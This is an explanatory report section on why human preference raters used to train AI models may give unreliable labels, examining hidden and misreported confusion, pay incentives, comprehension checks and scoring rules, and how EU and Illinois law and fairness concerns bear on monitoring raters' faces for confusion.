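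People judged answers less accurately when they felt that the model's full reasoning had helped them. When they called the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the model's answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that AI-written explanations of charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, but these were not test scores. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it, but predicted its decisions poorly.

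Explanations do not always mislead. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that AI explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and the share of wrong answers that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. The results may differ because an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check an argument, while a hard physics problem does not. The quicksort rater's situation is closer to that of the people given the physics problems.

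Explanations do not always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were equally confident with and without explanations. Without explanations, their confidence averaged 5.86 out of 7 when the advice was right and 5.70 when it was wrong. With a gap that small, a rater's confidence in a single label would be very weak evidence of whether the label was correct.

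### Hidden: knowing and not saying

Some of Wu's participants noticed swaps without objecting. Eleven people objected to at least one swap, and another nine never objected but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, though the questionnaire may have prompted some of them to work it out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured pupil dilation during similar experiments and report evidence that people detect some swaps without saying so.

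Those participants would have lost little by speaking up, but a rater who admits confusion may look incompetent to the people who pay her. Zambrano and colleagues cite research showing that people learn to filter the emotions they display, typically more as they get older, and that they describe themselves too favorably even in anonymous surveys. They suggest that a private report may reveal feelings that students would not show in front of classmates. A rater working at home, though, may feel that reporting confusion to the company is less private than frowning.

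Crowdworkers also have a financial reason to hide confusion, because their access to work can depend on how much of their past work clients approved. Wu accepted only Prolific workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, and Meyers and colleagues required 99% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Under the 99% requirement, a worker with 300 approved tasks would become ineligible at the fourth rejection. Clients may not reject a task because the worker admits to being confused, but workers can't be sure of that, so it is safer for them not to mention it.

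No published study appears to have tested a confusion detector on people who were trying to hide their confusion. In the study of the robot that explained recipes, people noticed mistakes without showing it in a way strangers could recognise, even though they had little reason to hide it. Raters who know that a frown counts against them would probably show even less. Recording raters with a camera, even where the law allows it, could therefore make their confusion harder to see.

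Gaze and reading path may be harder to control than facial expression. A rater can relax her brow, but if she's stuck she may still go back and forth between the responses. She can avoid that too by asking a chatbot which response is better. Cox reported that some OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI in their work. A rater who did this would leave a short, smooth reading path and a label that reflected the chatbot's judgment instead of her own.

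### Misreported: false confidence, false confusion and forced answers

Raters may claim confidence they don't have because the pay rewards it. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how likely each program was to be correct and paid them as follows.

| Decision | Payment |
|---|---|
| Right, with 100% confidence | $9 |
| Right, with 75% confidence | $4 |
| Unsure (50%) | $2 |
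| Wrong, with 75% confidence | $2 |
| Wrong, with 100% confidence | $1 |

An evaluator who has no idea whether a program works earns $2 for answering 50%, but an average of $5 for picking an answer at random and claiming certainty. The researchers wanted to discourage evaluators from choosing 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as true probabilities. Evaluators did not answer only to maximize their pay, since they accepted many wrong programs at 75% confidence instead of 100%. Still, a company that paid raters this way could not use their stated confidence to detect confusion.

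Raters can also misreport in the opposite direction, by claiming confusion to avoid hard work. Suppose a company pays $1 per comparison, and half the comparisons take two minutes while the other half take six. A rater who does them all earns $15 an hour. If she can skip the hard ones unpaid, taking 20 seconds for each, she earns about $26 an hour. If skips also pay $1, she earns about $51. Nobody appears to have measured how often preference raters do this. False reports of confusion would be concentrated on hard prompts, as honest ones would be, so a developer could not tell them apart by where they occur.

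Raters can also give a meaningless answer without lying, because they have to answer something. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this problem to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option to a survey sharply changes the spread of answers. Ghafouri and colleagues caution that these findings may not fully apply to preference labels, because choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task than stating a political opinion.

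GlobalLogic's instruction to stop skipping specialist prompts would have produced forced answers of this kind. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who gets a specialised cardiology question. Such a contractor might understand little more than the response's tone and layout.

### What each signal would show

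Nobody has tested these signals case by case on preference raters, so most of the entries below are inferences from the studies above.

| | Face and voice | Gaze and reading path | Self-report | Test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | No confusion to show | Looks normal, perhaps with less rereading | "I understood" | Wrong answer, if the question covers the point the rater missed |
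| Hidden | Weak or absent | Looping or long pauses may remain | Silence or denial | Wrong answer, unless the rater guesses well or gets help |
| Misreported: false confidence | May contradict the report | May contradict the report | Misleading | Wrong answer |
| Misreported: false confusion | Calm, but so are many confused people | Very little reading | Misleading | Useless, because the rater can fail on purpose |
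| Misreported: forced answer | Confused or bored | Often skimming | The form has no suitable option | Wrong answer if the rater is lost, right answer if they merely have no preference |

Having raters repeat a comparison later would reveal some forced answers but few unnoticed errors. The man who missed the bug would probably miss it again a week later and make the same choice.

### Questions, known answers and restating

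A comprehension question could ask what Response A's program returns for −1, −2, 3. The man who missed the bug would wrongly answer 3, which would reveal his error. The question would work just as well on someone who was hiding confusion or overstating confidence.

Suppose raters fail to understand 200 of 1,000 comparisons, and each comparison comes with a four-option question. If they guess on those 200, they get 150 wrong. If they also slip on 10% of the other 800, they get another 80 wrong. About 65% of the wrong answers would then reflect a real failure to understand. With the same 200 cases, a detector as good as the face detector for silent readers would be right in about 31% of its flags, even if confusion and comprehension failure always occurred together. These error rates are invented, but the question has the advantage of measuring comprehension directly.

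The main drawback is the work of writing the questions. The writer has to understand both responses, and could simply label the pair instead. Questions therefore make most sense for pairs that many raters will judge, or for a sample used to check other signals. An AI model could reduce the work by writing them, though somebody would have to check them. A question that takes half a minute to answer also makes a two-minute comparison 25% longer.

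Questions can also give away the answer, since asking a rater about −1, −2, 3 may lead her to the bug. The company should therefore ask after she has chosen, let her revise her choice, and keep both the original and the revision. If she reverses her choice after seeing the bug, the original label was unreliable in the sense used here.

Companies can also mix in items with known answers, such as a correct explanation paired with a copy containing a planted error. These help identify raters who often miss errors, whether or not the raters notice or admit their confusion. But, like reliability scores based on disagreement, they measure the rater's overall reliability, not the reliability of each label. Judging a rater accurately also takes many items. If a company requires 15 right answers out of 20, only 2% of raters who guess at random will pass, but 38% of raters who are right three quarters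 of the time will fail. None of the 20 comparisons produces new preference data.

Planted errors may also be too easy to spot. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the trained model made fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators look for. Raters who catch every planted mistake might still miss the subtler ones that matter most. Where raters differ only in taste, there is no known answer to check them against.

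Asking raters to restate an explanation in their own words can help them notice what they have missed. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* cites an experiment in which adults listed keywords for each text some time after reading it, then judged how well they had understood it. Gamma rose from 0.27 to 0.70, so their judgements put 85% of pairs of texts in the right order instead of 64%. The delay matters because people who summarise a text straight away can rely on their memory of its wording. A rater would have to read several pairs of responses and come back to them later, which would slow the work considerably.

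A drop in confidence after restating is harder to interpret. In Meyers and colleagues' first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices and tried to explain one of them. Their ratings fell both for that device and for devices they had not explained. Two further experiments compared people who explained something with people who did not and found the same effect, although more people dropped out of one group than the other. Explaining anything may make people feel less knowledgeable in general. If so, a rater who restates the quicksort explanation might become less sure about every response she reads that day, including the ones she understood.

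The restatement is better evidence than the change in confidence, if somebody reads it. A vague restatement would resemble the 71 vague reasons in Wu's study. Wu also disabled copying and pasting, but a rater could still get a restatement from a chatbot on another device. This remedy can catch unnoticed and hidden confusion, but it takes several minutes of writing and marking per pair.

### "Cannot judge" and pay for accurate confidence

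A "cannot judge" button helps with hidden confusion and forced answers because it gives raters a truthful option, but it does nothing for people who wrongly think they understand. Pressing it should not lower a rater's pay or approval record, either under the written rules or in practice. Hourly pay would prevent the loss of pay and remove the financial reason to skip hard items, although some raters would still skip them to avoid the effort. The company also loses labels on its hardest prompts and has to pay someone more qualified to judge them. To check whether raters are claiming confusion they don't have, it could occasionally send a skipped pair to other raters with a similar background.

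Payment can also make it worthwhile to report confidence accurately. Under a *proper scoring rule*, people earn the most on average by stating the probability they actually believe. One such rule uses squared errors. If a rater states a probability q that her decision is right, and the maximum payment is $9, she receives

9 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if she is right, and 9 × (1 − q²) if she is wrong.

The table compares this with the payments in Wen and colleagues' programming task, for someone who believes she has a 60% chance of being right.

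| Stated confidence | Average pay, programming task | Average pay, proper scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 | $6.75 |
| 60% | Not offered | $6.84 |
| 75% | $3.20 | $6.64 |
| 100% | $5.80 | $5.40 |

A rater who is 60% sure of her answer earns the most by claiming certainty under the programming task's payments, but by saying 60% under the scoring rule. The scoring rule gives her little reason to avoid small misstatements, since saying 50% instead costs her only 9 cents on average. It is also expensive, because a rater who reads nothing and always says 50% earns $6.75 per answer, while one who is right 90% of the time and says so averages $8.19. Subtracting a fixed sum from every payment would widen the relative gap, and honest reports would still earn the most on average, but a large enough deduction would mean that raters owed the company money for confident mistakes.

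Honest confidence reports help flag bad labels only if they tend to be lower for those labels. A rater who is right on 70% of pairs and says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her reports do not show which labels to doubt. If she could tell that she was 90% likely to be right on half the pairs and 50% likely on the other half, she would earn 36 cents more per decision, and her reports would show which half was less reliable. Readers' low gammas suggest that many people would struggle to tell such pairs apart.

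The scoring rule also cannot make people aware of errors they have not noticed. The man who missed the bug might honestly say he is 95% confident and receive 88 cents. The company must already know the right answer to calculate his payment, so the scores are more useful for pairs whose answers it does not know. If a rater is right on only 60% of the known items where she reports 90% confidence, the company can give her 90% labels on similar pairs a flip rate of 0.4 instead of 0.1.

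## The law and ethics of monitoring raters

Comprehension questions and confidence reports depend on the rater's cooperation, but a camera can record her face whether or not she wants to share what she feels. In the European Union, a company would probably break the law by using such a recording to infer confusion.

### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover (Pingen, 2025).

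The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The guidelines define a workplace as any physical or virtual space where people do tasks assigned by an employer or other organisation, and they include contractors and the self-employed. A freelance rater working from home would therefore be covered. One example they give of a banned practice is a call centre using webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions.

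The ban covers only inferences from *biometric data*, which the Act defines as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Under the guidelines, this includes facial expressions, voice, posture, keystrokes, eye tracking and brain activity, but not the content of written text. Software may also detect a facial expression, so long as nobody uses it to infer an emotion. For example, a broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, but may not infer from a missing smile that a presenter is unhappy.

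Neither the medical nor the safety exception would help a company that wanted more reliable preference labels. The Commission limits the medical exception to uses such as therapy with certified medical devices, and excludes general monitoring of stress. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not property, so it would not cover the quality of a dataset. Even where an exception applies, the employer should first consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

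The ban also applies only to AI. It would not cover a supervisor who watched raters by webcam and noted who looked puzzled, although data-protection law would still apply and the raters might mind just as much.

### Whether confusion counts as an emotion

The guidelines never mention confusion, so there are two ways to read the ban.

Under the wider reading, the ban covers confusion. The Commission says that "emotions" should be understood in a wide sense and that the Act's list, from happiness to amusement, is not exhaustive. Its examples of banned uses include inferring employees' boredom and students' interest and attention. If attention is close enough to an emotion to be covered, confusion seems to be too. The Commission also warns against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", and would presumably object to "cognitive state" as well.

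On the narrower reading, confusion is a state of knowledge, not an emotion. Some psychologists hold this view, and even D'Mello and Graesser, who classify confusion as an emotion, call that classification tentative. The law's wording gives this reading some support, because the definition of an emotion recognition system refers to "emotions or intentions" while the ban refers only to emotions (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). The Commission thinks the two should have a similar scope, but a court might decide that lawmakers chose the shorter wording on purpose.

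The wider reading seems much more likely to prevail, mainly because of the examples of boredom and attention. A detector that isn't explicitly trained to detect confusion would be harder to classify. Suppose a company had experts recheck 10,000 labels and trained software to predict from raters' faces which labels were wrong. The company could argue that the software infers errors, not feelings. The guidelines do allow an exam system that tracks where students look to catch cheating, because it infers no emotion. But a regulator might reply that software that learns to react to puzzled faces is still inferring confusion.

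Even if the company won that argument, the Act would still apply, because it separately classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. That classification brings duties such as risk management and human oversight.

The final text of the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Council of the EU, 2026), leaves the emotion ban and the two relevant definitions unchanged. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. It also adds bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

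Whether the Act applies also depends on location. It covers companies in the EU that use an AI system, and companies elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. It would therefore cover an outsourcing firm in Nairobi that filmed its raters and sent confusion flags to a developer in Paris. It might not cover the firm if the developer were in California, though someone could argue that the flags are used in the EU if a chatbot trained with them is sold there.

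The Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a product reaches the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. A university study with volunteers would more clearly qualify for an exemption than a trial on a company's working raters.

### Data protection, platform work and Illinois

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person, and Article 9 adds restrictions when a company processes them for that purpose. Software that measures how far a rater's brow has dropped, without checking who she is, may therefore handle biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. These measurements are still personal data if the company can link them to her, as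 are her mouse movements, response times and answers to questions. The company then needs a lawful basis for collecting any of these data and may collect no more than its purpose requires.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who get their work through online platforms. Article 7 bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state", or to infer that state from other data. The rule covers the self-employed and work done entirely online. It is not limited to biometric data, and confusion is a psychological state even if it is not an emotion, so neither doubt about the AI Act applies here.

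A website that distributes paid rating tasks and monitors its workers automatically seems to fit the directive's definition of a platform, but an outsourcing firm with ordinary employees may not. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and only four of the 27 met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). In the other 23, raters generally cannot enforce Article 7 against a private company until their country passes a law.

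Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. It doesn't mention emotions. Before collecting any of these biometrics, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks these rules negligently and $5,000 if it does so intentionally or recklessly.

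OpenFace and similar programs locate points on the face, which appears to count as a scan of face geometry under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. However, a federal appeals court held in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) that the Act doesn't cover face data that cannot identify anyone. A company might therefore avoid the law's requirements by keeping only brow and eyelid scores. This may not work, because the company usually knows who its raters are and Illinois courts don't have to follow the federal ruling.

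The two systems differ most over consent. An Illinois employer can make signing the release a condition of the job. The Platform Work Directive's preamble states that platforms should not rely on platform workers' consent, because these workers often cannot refuse without harming their position.

The table compares the signals when a company uses them to infer confusion. Most of the entries are interpretations that no court has tested.

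| Signal | AI Act ban | Platform Work Directive | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam video analysed by software | Probably banned | Banned | Written release probably needed |
| Gaze | Probably banned | Banned | Release probably needed if the software maps the face |
| Mouse movements | Probably banned, by analogy with keystrokes | Banned | Not covered |
| Response time | Unclear | Probably banned | Not covered |
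| "Were you confused?" | Not covered | Possibly banned | Not covered |
| "Could you follow both responses?" | Not covered | Probably allowed | Not covered |

It is unclear whether response time counts as biometric data. The guidelines treat typing rhythm as biometric, but the total time spent on a task contains much less information about how the person moves. A platform that wanted to stay clear of Article 7 could ask raters about the task rather than about their own state.

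Companies may also use some of these signals for other purposes. For example, they could record whether a rater ever scrolled to the end of Response A, which would show if she chose without reading it all and wouldn't involve inferring her feelings.

### Whose labels a biased detector would remove

The AI Act's preamble cites doubts about accuracy as one reason for the ban. It says that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that emotion recognition can lead to discriminatory outcomes.

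In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue found evidence of such differences by running photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial facial-analysis services. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players, even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as their smiles widened.

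Both services are now old, and Rhue did not test for confusion. The result is still a warning for confusion detection, because a lowered brow is a standard sign of anger and the best-known sign of confusion. Software that wrongly detects a lowered brow on some people's resting faces would misread them as both angry and confused.

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 labels come from one group of raters, and that every group is confused on 10% of its labels. The detector catches 70% of the labels given by confused raters in every group, but wrongly flags 40% of the remaining labels in this group and 20% in the others. It would then flag 43% of the group's labels and 25% of everyone else's. If the company dropped all the flagged labels, the group's share of the data would fall from 20% to 16%. The group would lose 360 more labels from unconfused raters than it would if its false-positive rate were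 20%.

This could change what the reward model learns wherever tastes differ. If 90% of the group and 41% of the other raters prefer a certain style of answer, that style wins 50.8% of the votes before filtering and 48.8% afterwards. The filter would reverse only close votes like this one, but it would weaken the group's influence on every question where the group disagrees with the majority.

Comparing each rater's face with her own usual expression, as Chen and colleagues did, should help with differences in resting faces, but it would not help if people in one group frown more when they concentrate. Mouse tracking has a similar problem, because a rater with a hand tremor may move the mouse in ways that look like hesitation.

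To check whether its detector is biased, a company has to know which group each rater belongs to, so it would have to collect still more personal information about them. The 2026 amendments allow companies to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to look for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination.

Even an unbiased detector could remove one group's labels more often. Raters working in their second language may really be confused more often by dense English text. Dropping the flagged labels would remove more of their errors, but also more of their preferences on matters they understood well enough. Translating the responses or giving these raters more time would avoid this.

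### How monitoring changes the work

On average, monitoring people doesn't seem to make them work better, which makes the intrusion harder to justify. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2022), by Ravid, White and colleagues, combined 94 samples covering about 23,000 people. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01), and monitored people were slightly more stressed (a correlation of 0.11). Their attitudes were better when the monitoring was more open and less invasive. A camera that looks for confusion is among the most invasive kinds of monitoring.

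Even if monitoring has no effect on average, it may help some people and hinder others. In a data-entry experiment by Aiello and Kolb (1995), monitoring made highly skilled people faster and less skilled people slower. If rating works the same way, a camera might help a programmer who recognises a bug at once and hinder a novice who is struggling with an explanation of quicksort. This is a guess, because comparing text differs from entering data.

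The Platform Work Directive's preamble also says that automated monitoring tends to raise the pace of work and is likely to increase stress and anxiety. If distress shifts people's preferences, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect, monitoring raters to find unreliable labels could make some labels unreliable by distressing the raters.

Monitoring may change raters' facial expressions as well as their work, since they may hide their confusion from the camera. A detector trained on volunteers who faced no consequences for looking confused could become less accurate once raters know what it is for. Secret recording would avoid this problem, but it would give raters no say in whether they are recorded, and both the GDPR and the Illinois law require companies to tell people what they collect.

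### The case for a confusion flag

Platforms already monitor raters with approval records and planted questions, but these don't account for confusion. A rater who gets a question outside her field may be marked down for guessing wrong, even though it should not have been sent to her. A confusion flag could protect her by showing that the problem was with the task.

It could also improve the tasks. If 30 of the 50 raters who saw the quicksort pair were flagged, the company would have good reason to send the pair to programmers or add a short explanation of the terms. The company would not need to know who the 30 were. Raters would then spend less time guessing, and the company would get better labels.

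Monitoring raters by video would be fair only if they could refuse without losing work and a confusion flag could never affect their pay or approval record. The software could run on the rater's own computer and delete the video immediately.

These safeguards would probably not make the system legal in the EU. The Commission allows emotion recognition for personal training if the results do not reach human resources and have no effect on the working relationship. A private prompt, such as "You seem stuck. Would you like to skip this one?", might qualify if its purpose was to help the rater learn. A flag used to decide which labels to keep is much less likely to qualify, because its purpose is to improve the company's dataset. Reporting only totals would not clearly help either, because the software must still analyze each person's face.

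A "cannot judge" button that raters could press without penalty would provide most of these benefits without a camera, and counting the presses would show which tasks need fixing. A camera could mainly help by detecting confusion in raters who chose not to press the button. Their consent to monitoring is also the most doubtful, since they have already decided not to tell the company that they are confused.
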